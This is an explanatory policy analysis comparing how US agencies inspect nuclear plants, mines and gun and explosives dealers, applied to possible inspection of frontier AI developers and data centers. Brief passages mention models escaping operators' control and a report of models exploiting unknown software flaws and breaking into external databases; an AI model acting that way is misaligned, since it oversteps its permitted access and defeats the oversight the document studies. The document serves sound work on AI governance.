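# Inspection of nuclear plants, mines and gun dealers as a model for inspecting AI developers and data centers

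## What the three agencies inspect, and what there is to inspect in AI

A compliance inspection is a visit by government officials to check whether a business follows the rules for its industry. It differs from a criminal search, in which police look for evidence of a particular crime and ordinarily need a judge's warrant. Three US federal agencies routinely conduct compliance inspections without warrants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects nuclear plants, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) inspects gun dealers and companies that make, sell or use explosives.

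Some researchers would like governments to inspect AI companies in a similar way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed audits of large data centers and eventually visits from regulators, and took much of the scheme from nuclear regulation. His main reason was that training the most capable general-purpose AI models takes huge, visible and expensive facilities, so regulators could concentrate on the five to ten companies worldwide that train them, known as frontier developers. How far the comparison holds depends on what an inspector would look at and which harm the visit is supposed to prevent. The existing agencies already differ a good deal on both points.

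### Nuclear plants

The United States had 94 operating power reactors at 54 plants in March 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*. That month the NRC sent annual assessment letters to 95 reactors (NRC 2026). The extra one is Palisades in Michigan, a closed plant that its owner is bringing back into service. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that it had fuel in the reactor but was still in cold shutdown at the end of November. The NRC therefore began overseeing the plant well before it could produce power.

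Only 21 parent companies own the reactors, by the NRC's count from early 2025. The agency also oversees 29 research and test reactors, nine facilities that process or enrich nuclear fuel, and more than 2,000 licenses for hospitals, universities and firms that use radioactive materials. NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that Congress requires a license for civilian uses of nuclear material. All of these operators are therefore licensees, and they accept inspection as a condition of the license.

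The NRC's main concern is a large release of radiation that would endanger people outside the plant. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety, and through the 1960s a growing number of critics accused it of regulating too gently. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the commission, and the NRC opened in January 1975. Four years later, small equipment failures led to an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that melted about half of a reactor core. The agency then paid much more attention to operator training, human error and each plant's operating record, according to NRC's *Our History*, and its inspectors have examined how staff work as well as the equipment ever since.

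The NRC's regulation of nuclear technology is less clearly separated from promoting it than it used to be. Its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) describes the agency's mission as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, and lists deregulation among the agency's priorities.

### Mines

MSHA covers far more sites. Its *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* reports 12,568 mines in 2025, of which 886 produced coal and the rest metals, stone, sand and other minerals. About 327,000 people worked in them, and 28 died. Mining mainly endangers the workers on the site, whereas the NRC is chiefly concerned with people who live near a plant.

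MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* shows that Congress built the power to inspect mines in stages, each of which did little alone. In 1910, after a decade in which coal mining killed more than 2,000 people a year, Congress created a Bureau of Mines that could do research but could not inspect. Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941, but they had no safety standards to apply. Congress added standards in 1947 without any means of enforcing them, and they lapsed after a year. The 1952 law brought annual inspections of certain underground coal mines and let inspectors order people out when danger was imminent, but it set no fines for breaking safety standards.

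Federal mine inspection expanded after a series of disasters. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners in 1968. According to MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, it led to the law that brought regular federal inspection to every coal mine and fines for every violation. That law did not cover metal mines. In 1972 a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 people. In 1976 two explosions struck the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky within days of each other. The second killed 11 people, including three mine inspectors, according to Mining Monthly's *Life saving law*. The Mine Act of 1977 put all mines under one statute and created MSHA within the Department of Labor.

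As with nuclear power, there was a dispute in mining over whether one agency should both promote an industry and police it. The Bureau of Mines helped develop the country's mineral resources, and in 1973 the Secretary of the Interior moved enforcement out of it to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Governments also want the AI industry to grow, so anyone deciding where to house an AI inspectorate would face the same choice.

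### Gun dealers and explosives companies

ATF runs two inspection programs with the same staff of industry operations investigators. Its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 722 investigators. The programs rest on separate laws and work differently enough that it is a mistake to treat "ATF inspections" as one thing.

The firearms program covers 127,739 licensees. Almost 50,000 are collectors, and the other 78,000 or so are businesses, mostly dealers, manufacturers and pawnbrokers. Many are tiny, and 39% of the premises that investigators visited between 2016 and 2020 were single-family homes, according to ATF's *Industry Regulation*. Congress passed the governing law, the Gun Control Act of 1968, after the assassinations of President John Kennedy, Martin Luther King Jr. and Senator Robert Kennedy. ATF's *Gun Control Act* describes stricter licensing of the trade as one of the law's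 main effects.

The harm from a gun shop usually comes later and elsewhere, when one of its guns reaches someone who uses it in a crime. Inspectors therefore look for guns that have gone missing or reached the wrong buyer. They also check that the dealer's records are good enough for tracing, in which ATF follows a gun found by police from its maker through the dealer to its buyer. ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspections* lists preventing trafficking and ensuring that traces succeed as the aims of inspection. The agency received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025, so it uses dealers' records heavily.

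The explosives program is much smaller, with 8,955 licenses and permits. Well over half are permits for companies that blast or otherwise use explosives but do not sell them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Explosives Inspection Program* (2013) lists uses including mining, quarrying, construction, making air bags and breaking up kidney stones. Federal control began with a law passed in 1970. The law's criminal provisions were a response to a wave of bombings in the late 1960s, while its licensing rules were meant to help the states control manufacture, sale and storage, as the Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes* explains. A second law, the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, required ATF to inspect every licensee's storage at regular intervals.

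Storage matters more here than in the gun trade because explosives can go off where they are kept as well as be stolen. ATF's *Explosives in the United States* lists unsafe and unsecured storage together as the things the agency guards against. With some exceptions, Congress capped the number of routine inspections of a gun dealer, but it set a minimum for explosives companies. A quarry that blasts rock can answer to two agencies for the same explosives, because ATF is responsible for the license and the storage, and MSHA for how the crew uses the explosives on site.

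### What an inspector could look at in AI

A current AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer with the weights and the right software can run the model. Most of the things an inspector might want to see are places where people produce or use the weights, or records of what they did with them.

At the developer's offices, staff decide what to train, write the code, choose the tests and approve releases. There is little equipment to examine, so an inspector would mostly interview people and read documents, much as the NRC does when it studies how a plant trains its operators.

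The machinery is in data centers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a data center for frontier AI as an industrial building with its own heavy power supply and cooling, housing tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations. It is the closest thing on this list to a mine or a reactor. An inspector can walk through it, count the chips and look for tampering. Belfield suggests checking the results against the owner's reports of how customers used the machines.

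It is harder to see what happens inside a data center. In a training run, accelerators process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and the model acquires its abilities through slight adjustments to its weights at each step. Once the run ends, the same chips are used for other work, and an inspector who arrives a month later finds logs and saved files. The most useful of those files are checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during the run. A tester with access to them could see how the model's abilities emerged, and Belfield proposes independent testing throughout training for a similar reason.

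Weights and checkpoints are also worth stealing, because whoever copies the weights has the model without paying for the data center. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Counting stock can reveal that a gun is missing, but it would not reveal that weights had been copied, because the original stays in place. An inspector would have to examine the security around the files. In 2024 Belfield judged that no company reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

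Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that a model would evade human control. The test records include the tasks, the model's answers, the test conditions and the staff's conclusions. These records are the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear plant's maintenance log. But developers are reporting on their own products, and Heim and colleagues warn that companies have growing incentives to obscure such results.

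Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before public release. Staff may have it write software or run experiments, with access to the company's own systems. Before release, outsiders cannot try the model and may not know it exists. A regulator who waited for the release would miss this period. Regulators oversaw the Palisades nuclear plant before it restarted, which is a precedent for overseeing models before they are released.

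AI combines two kinds of risk found in the older industries. Theft of a model's weights, or criminals' use of a model, resembles the risk from the gun trade, where the damage happens far from the inspected premises. A model escaping its operators' control is more like a reactor accident, because the danger starts with the operation itself. An inspectorate designed for only one kind of risk would look in the wrong places for the other.

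### Developers and compute providers

The company that trains a model often does not own the data center. Compute, the computing work of training or running a model, requires so much expensive equipment that many developers rent the equipment from companies that Heim and colleagues call compute providers. Their examples from 2024 include OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Some companies, including Google and Meta, are both developers and providers, and Heim and colleagues argue that a firm should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal.

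The split matters because each company knows different things. A provider has the customer's billing details and basic data on how hard the hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to develop ways of telling whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. But finding out what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, requires the customer's code and data. So an inspector at the data center might establish that a large training run took place and learn nothing about whether the resulting model is dangerous. An inspector at the developer's office could read every test report and still miss an undisclosed run on rented machines. The quarry with its two inspectorates is a rough parallel, though both of its agencies deal with the same operator.

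### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers also need a rule for deciding which developers to watch, and they have mostly chosen one based on the amount of compute used in training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is considered by default to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

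If a data center devotes 50,000 accelerators to one training run and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 per second. At that rate, the run crosses the European threshold after about six days and the American one after about 58. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figures, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

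Belfield concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct than regulating them by the compute used to train them. But developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it, whereas they must plan the compute in advance. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to decide where to look before there is anything to test, and the threshold spares smaller companies the burden of regulation. This works only while more compute keeps producing more capable models. Belfield names better algorithms and training spread over many sites as developments that would weaken his case. For example, a developer who found a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute could fall below the threshold.

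### Five questions for comparing the systems

The NRC, MSHA and the two ATF programs grew out of different disasters and guard against different harms, but the same questions apply to all of them and to any scheme for AI:

1. Who may enter, and on what authority? An ATF officer, for instance, can walk into most explosives businesses during working hours without a warrant.
2. How often do inspectors come, and do some of them stay? The NRC bases resident inspectors permanently at each plant, and some AI companies now admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company under an agreement with it.
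3. How much warning does the business get?
4. What may the inspectors see, copy, count and test, and whom may they question?
5. What follows when they find something wrong?

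## The right to enter without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which normally means that officials need the owner's consent or a warrant (a judge's written permission) to search a business, just as they do to search a home. In 1967 the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers routine safety inspections as well as criminal investigations. Gun dealers and mines have to let inspectors in without a warrant under an exception for closely regulated industries. The cases that created this exception give a fair idea of what Congress would have to write to let inspectors enter AI companies on the same terms.

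### How the exception grew

In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, whom officials had long supervised closely. It extended this to gun dealers two years later in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). The defendant was a pawnshop owner with a federal license to sell sporting weapons. A city policeman and a federal Treasury agent visited his shop, where the agent inspected his books and asked to see a locked storeroom. The owner asked whether the agent had a warrant. According to the Court, the agent replied that he did not, but that the Gun Control Act authorized the inspection. The storeroom contained guns that the owner was not licensed to hold.

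The Court gave two reasons for upholding the search. First, inspections deter wrongdoing only if they are unannounced and perhaps frequent, and requiring a warrant would interfere with that. Second, a dealer who accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will look at his records and stock, so he can't expect much privacy for them.

The next case began in 1975, when an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to inspect an ordinary workplace, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector past the customer area without a warrant, and refused again when the government returned with a court order. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, five votes to three, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The workplace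 safety law covered nearly every business with employees and let inspectors in the field decide whom to search and when. The majority was wary of that much discretion, partly because British customs officers had once used general warrants to search colonial merchants' premises at will.

But the warrant the U.S. Supreme Court demanded was easy to get. OSHA only had to show a judge that it had picked the firm under a neutral plan, based for instance on how many people worked in each industry. It did not need evidence that the firm had broken a rule. The judge could issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspector could still turn up unannounced. The government worried about the extra work, but the Court answered that most businesses would probably consent to inspection without a warrant.

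Mines did qualify for the exception. In July 1978 a federal inspector visited a Wisconsin quarry company to see whether it had corrected 25 violations. About an hour into the visit, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to get a warrant. A district court sided with Dewey, reasoning that quarries had come under federal regulation only in 1966 and so lacked a long tradition of supervision. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981).

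The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the Mine Act from the workplace safety law because the Mine Act covers a single, notoriously dangerous industry, sets a minimum number of inspections, and has inspectors enforce standards that mine operators can read. Owners therefore know what to expect, and inspectors have little room to single anyone out. The age of the regulation mattered less to the Court than how thorough and regular it was. Otherwise, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote, a new industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspection, however carefully Congress designed the program.

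Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought the Court's reasoning would also justify searches that the Court would not allow. Congress had regulated drug crime thoroughly and for longer than it had regulated mining, he pointed out, yet the Court would still strike down a law allowing warrantless searches of property suspected of housing drugs. He voted to allow the quarry inspection because anyone could see most of the quarry from outside. That argument would not support a warrantless inspection of the files in a data center.

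### The three conditions

The Court turned these rulings into a test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. Five plainclothes police officers arrived around noon one day in 1982 and asked for his license and for the book in which state law required him to record his vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers ran identification numbers from the yard through a police computer, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested him. By six votes to three, the Court upheld the search. It held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

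1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

The last condition most affects how legislators write inspection laws. A warrant shows the owner that the search is lawful and what it covers, and it limits what the officers may do. A statute can give the same notice if it is detailed enough that anyone in the trade must know that inspectors will come and why. It can restrain the officers by limiting the time, place and scope of the visit.

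The U.S. Supreme Court found the few limits in New York's law sufficient to allow inspection without a warrant, even though the law did not cap the number of visits. Officers could come only during business hours, inspect only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, and examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records were supposed to cover. Police officers could carry out the inspection, and finding evidence of a crime did not invalidate it, as long as the regulation had a genuine administrative purpose.

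Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the business was hardly regulated, while the majority considered it closely regulated. A dismantler had to register, pay a fee, display the registration, keep the book and allow inspections. New York City placed similar or heavier burdens on bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths and sightseeing guides. Brennan also argued that the inspections could not count as evidence of close regulation, since a legislature could then qualify for the exception just by ordering inspections. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to apply the exception under the state's constitution. A state legislature that wants warrantless AI inspections may therefore have to meet a stricter standard under its own constitution than under the federal one.

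The Supreme Court also took a stricter view of warrantless inspections in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on request. A hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot and risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued, and the Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. The majority held that owners must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they are penalized for refusing it.

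The city replied that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and automobile junkyards. She found that hotels were not inherently dangerous and that their rules on licenses, taxes and clean linen resembled those for many other businesses. Citing a brief Google had filed in support of the motel owners, she wrote that if such general rules were enough, it would be hard to think of a business that did not qualify. The city's rule would have failed even for a closely regulated industry, because it did not limit which hotels officers searched or how often.

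In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little read the decision as restricting the earlier doctrine. But the list of four covers only the Supreme Court's own rulings. Open Casebook names three federal appeals courts that have applied the exception to inspections under food and drug law.

### The four entry powers

Nuclear power is not among the Supreme Court's four industries either, and NRC inspectors enter plants under the terms of the license. 10 CFR 50.70, which FindLaw reproduces, requires license holders and applicants to let the NRC inspect their records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. At a licensed site, an inspector who has shown identification and met the security and radiation rules gets immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Because the rule covers applicants, the NRC can inspect a project before anyone has permission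 to run it.

MSHA's power is broader and simpler. Section 103(a) of the Mine Act (*Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*) gives inspectors "a right of entry to, upon, or through any coal or other mine." MSHA does not license mines, so a company becomes subject to inspection by operating one.

Gun dealers have more protection than the Constitution requires. The 1968 law at issue in the pawnshop case let officials enter during business hours without giving a reason. Congress narrowed it in 1986. Under the current version, 18 U.S.C. 923(g)(1), investigators need no warrant for an annual compliance inspection, for a criminal investigation of someone other than the dealer, or for tracing a gun, according to the archived ATF page *Firearms Legal Info*. ATF can make only one annual inspection in any 12 months. To inspect a dealer's records and stock for other reasons, it needs a warrant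 from a federal magistrate judge. It must show reasonable cause to believe that the dealer has broken the law and that the evidence is on the premises, which is much more than OSHA has to show for its warrants.

The explosives law, 18 U.S.C. 843(f), is closer to the old gun law. ATF may enter the premises and storage places of licensees and user permit holders during business hours to examine the required records and any explosives kept there. It needs no warrant or suspicion, and there is no annual limit on inspections.

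All four powers are limited to particular things as well as particular places, so an inspector who may enter a building may not be allowed to read every file in it. In a 1979 case, a judge upheld a coal company's refusal to show MSHA certain business records, because the Mine Act did not require the company to keep them. This would be a serious limitation at an AI company, where most of the evidence is in files and messages. Inspectors would have a clear right only to documents that the law required developers to keep, such as test results, training logs and records of who had access to the weights.

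### When the operator refuses

Inspectors who have a right to enter usually may not force their way in. The Mine Act, for example, bars forcible entry. If a mine operator refuses entry, the MSHA inspector can issue a citation, which may lead to a fine, and the government can ask a federal court to order the operator to let inspectors in. The operator can use the same proceedings to argue that the inspection is unlawful or to ask for protection of its secrets. In one earlier case, a court ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

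The Tracey Slope Mine, a small coal mine in Pennsylvania, employed three to five people underground. In February 1982 a methane explosion there seriously injured three miners. Section 103(i) of the Mine Act required at least one extra inspection every five working days at any mine where a gas explosion had caused death or serious injury in the previous five years, so MSHA put the mine on that schedule. By early 1987 inspectors had spent 142 days at the mine in two years and had written 24 citations.

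Five months before the five-year period ended, the owners wrote to MSHA asking to leave the schedule, but they got no written answer. Two days after it ended, an inspector arrived for another of the extra inspections. Randy Rothermel, one of the owners, turned him away but said he would allow any other type of inspection. The inspector issued a citation, waited 45 minutes, asked again and was refused again. He then issued a withdrawal order. Such orders normally remove people from all or part of a mine until the operator has dealt with a problem, but this one did not stop anyone from going in. MSHA issued another citation a week later. The owners allowed the inspection in late March, so MSHA never went to court for an injunction.

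The owners contested the citations and won. In *MSHA v. Tracey & Partners* (1989), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent tribunal for disputes under the Mine Act, ruled three to two that the authority for the extra inspections had expired on the anniversary. MSHA argued that its general right of entry covered the visit anyway. The majority replied that the inspector could have used that right, under which the owners had offered to admit him, but had insisted on using the expired authority. The two dissenters thought this absurd. They wrote that every mine inspection rests on the general right and that the decision turned enforcement into a game of "Simon Says" in which the inspector had to use the right words.

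The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission warned that operators still turn inspectors away at their own legal risk, since an operator who turns out to be wrong can face a fine, a court order or both. But in this case a company successfully refused one type of inspection while remaining open to others. A frontier AI developer has far more lawyers than a mine with five workers, and would probably study the wording of any AI inspection law at least as closely.

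The other two agencies can revoke a business's license. The NRC's inspection rule does not specify what happens after a refusal, but the agency has general powers to seek an injunction, fine the company, or suspend or revoke its license. ATF can revoke a gun dealer's license if the dealer willfully breaks the Gun Control Act, and it can revoke an explosives company's license even if the violation was not willful. Any of these businesses could therefore lose the right to operate by refusing an inspection, which is probably a bigger deterrent than a fine. Nobody needs a license to train an AI model, so an AI inspectorate would lack this deterrent unless lawmakers created it.

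### What officials can demand from AI developers

The AI laws passed so far mostly impose duties that stop short of requiring companies to admit an inspector. A company that must publish a document decides what goes into it, within the law's requirements. If it must hire an auditor, an outsider examines its work, but as a contractor with no government powers. Only a duty to admit an official would let the government see the premises for itself.

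California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish safety information, and it gives no official a right to enter an office or data center. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal deployment. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

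Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the California approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The verification is much less developed so far. An official can look for contradictions between a company's framework and its incident reports, but has no right under SB 53 to check either against the company's internal test records. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating AI and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

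New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers above the same revenue level to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Again, the law gives the state no inspectors with a right of entry.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor for a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework, which California cannot do from the documents alone. But the auditor depends on the company's cooperation in a way that a mine inspector does not. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still pending in Congress, so it does not yet give anyone a right of entry.

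The European Union has gone further in giving officials direct access, at least to the models. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand source code and access to the model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or by other technical means.

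Neither article lets officials enter premises. EU lawmakers had already included such a power in the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. Article 69 of that act lets the Commission enter a very large platform's premises, copy its records and require staff to explain its algorithms. The AI Act may still allow entry in one case. When one company makes both a model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over the product, and under EU law those include entering business premises. But these powers concern the product on the market, so it is doubtful that officials could use them to inspect a training run or a model that the company uses only internally.

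Remote access is a reasonable way to test a known model, but officials depend on the company to connect them to the right version and can't search for a model they haven't been told about. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. That power is closer to the NRC's power over a license than anything in the American state laws.

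### Could frontier AI count as closely regulated?

If Congress or a state created an inspectorate, its officers would need warrants unless the courts accepted frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. The case against accepting it is fairly strong at the moment. Developers do not need a license, and the oldest of the state laws has been in force for less than a year. Those laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. They set few technical standards for the work itself, whereas mine operators must follow detailed rules on matters such as ventilation and roof supports. A court applying the hotel decision would probably require more extensive regulation than this. It might also worry about privacy, because an AI company's servers can hold millions of customers' conversations, which reveal much more than a hotel register.

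However, the lack of a federal license and the short history of AI regulation weaken the case for warrantless inspection less than they seem to. Mines have no federal license either, and quarries had been under federal regulation for only 12 years when Dewey sent the inspector away. New York had added inspections to its junkyard law just three years before the police searched Burger's yard. The Supreme Court also treated similar laws in other states as evidence that junkyards were closely regulated, and New York and Illinois have now followed California in regulating AI. Singer and colleagues report that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into external databases, so a government would have little trouble showing a substantial interest in preventing worse incidents.

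It would be harder to show that warrantless entry is necessary. The usual argument is that evidence could disappear while inspectors wait for a warrant, and a developer could certainly delete a log faster than a junkyard could get rid of a stolen car. But the hotel case weakens this argument, because when the city warned that hotels would falsify their registers if they could demand a review first, the Court replied that officers could get a warrant without telling the hotel or guard the register until the hearing. Guarding files on thousands of machines would be harder than guarding a book, but a warrant obtained without notice would work much as it does for a workplace inspection. Belfield counts only five to ten frontier developers worldwide, so applying for warrants would hardly overwhelm an agency. MSHA, which inspects more than 12,000 mines, has a much stronger argument that warrants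 would be impractical.

The current state laws would therefore probably not support warrantless entry, even if a legislature added an inspection clause to one of them. Brennan objected to that kind of addition in the junkyard case. A federal law with technical standards, required records and a fixed inspection schedule would have a better chance, particularly if it required officials to go to court when they are refused entry, as the Mine Act does. The schedule could vary by site, but officials could not have complete freedom to choose when and where to inspect.

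The law would also need careful limits on time, place and scope. Limiting inspections to business hours would mean little at a data center that runs all night. Most data centers have nothing to do with frontier training, so the law might apply only to sites used for training runs above a compute threshold. Scope would be the hardest to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the workplace case that it is particularly important to define a search carefully when it involves documents, and nearly everything at an AI company is a document of some kind. Congress could reduce the risk of losing in court by providing for warrants under a neutral plan. Inspectors could then visit frontier developers without evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not the industry qualifies for the exception.

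## How often inspectors come and how many it takes

Congress requires MSHA to inspect each mine a minimum number of times and limits how often ATF may routinely inspect a gun dealer. It left the schedule for reactors to the NRC, which plans its inspections in hours. An AI inspectorate would need a rule for how often to inspect, and enough inspectors to follow it.

### A minimum, a maximum and a budget of hours

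MSHA must inspect every underground mine "in its entirety" at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The U.S. Code also requires spot inspections, which may cover only part of a mine, at mines that release a lot of methane or another explosive gas. A mine that releases more than a million cubic feet in 24 hours must have a spot inspection at least every five working days, or about 50 a year. The interval is 10 working days for mines that release more than 500,000 cubic feet and 15 for those that release more than 200,000. The five-day schedule also applies to mines with some other especially hazardous condition, and to mines like Tracey Slope that have had a serious gas explosion in the past five years.

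ATF may make at most one routine inspection of a gun dealer in any 12 months. The law sets no minimum, but ATF aims to visit each dealer every three years. For explosives companies, Congress requires ATF to inspect each licensee at least once every three years, which means roughly 3,000 inspections a year.

The NRC runs a baseline inspection program at every nuclear plant and adds inspections where a plant performs badly. When the program began in 2000, it took about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site each year. By early 2026 it took 2,012 hours for a typical plant with two reactors, close to one person's full working year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Most plants get only the baseline. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were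 in the top performance category for 2025, and the other five had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve.

### The NRC's cuts

The NRC is now reducing those hours sharply. Each inspection procedure sets a range for the number of samples, which are individual checks of equipment or work. Inspectors used to aim for the middle of the range, but since July 2025 they have aimed for the minimum. In February 2026 the agency's staff also proposed merging or shrinking many of the procedures, and the commissioners approved most of the plan on March 25. Together with cuts to security inspections, the changes reduce baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That would leave about 1,250 hours a year at the typical plant.

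The NRC's commissioners decided to cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws in safety equipment, from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58, by the NRC's own figures. The staff had proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners chose to hold it only every three years. The staff also wanted to abolish a separate team inspection of how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps that inspection, but every three years instead of every two and with a smaller team.

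NRC staff proposed cutting security inspections by about 50%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The commissioners approved an overhaul in April. By 2028, the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards and will instead watch the plant's owner run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

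The NRC argues that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that might have led to a damaged reactor core has fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved. In *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Douglas Weaver attributed these improvements partly to equipment that plants added after the Fukushima accident. But the improvements happened under a program of about 2,000 hours a year, so they are weak evidence of how plants will perform with 1,250. The staff conceded that it could not calculate exactly how many hours are enough. It was also working under a 2024 law to make the program more efficient and a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

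Weaver noted that the NRC could raise the hours again if safety declined significantly. The agency will review the new engineering inspections after two years and plans to complete a broader assessment in December 2028. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the agency had adequately studied the combined effect of all its changes.

The NRC could do this without a new vote in Congress on the number of hours. MSHA could not lawfully cut its two yearly inspections of a quarry to one, because the statute sets that minimum. Lawmakers writing an AI inspection law would have to decide how much to trust a future agency with that choice. A fixed number would protect inspections from political changes, but it could become outdated in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

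### What the agencies manage in practice

A legal minimum does not guarantee that the inspections take place. MSHA told Congress and the public that it had completed all its required inspections in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and all but one in 2021. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that the agency had failed to complete 1,589 between fiscal 2018 and 2021. That is only about 2% of the 78,598 inspections the auditors analyzed, but Congress could not have learned about the gap from MSHA's figures.

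Most of the missing inspections involved idle mines. MSHA inspectors arrive unannounced, so they sometimes find nobody working. The agency let such a visit replace a full inspection, and the auditors found 982 cases. MSHA's leaders argued that these were attempted inspections, but the auditors answered that nobody had inspected the mine. They estimated that in another 598 cases inspectors had recorded a full inspection in the computer beforehand and had not corrected the entry when the inspection did not happen. A 2011 audit had found similar problems.

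MSHA also decides which mines need inspecting. The Mine Act makes no exception for inactive mines, but MSHA's policy requires no inspections at mines it lists as temporarily idle, and only one a year at surface mines that work intermittently. An AI inspectorate would likewise have to decide how to treat data centers between training runs. If visits at those times counted toward the minimum number of inspections, the inspectorate could meet it without ever seeing a frontier model in training.

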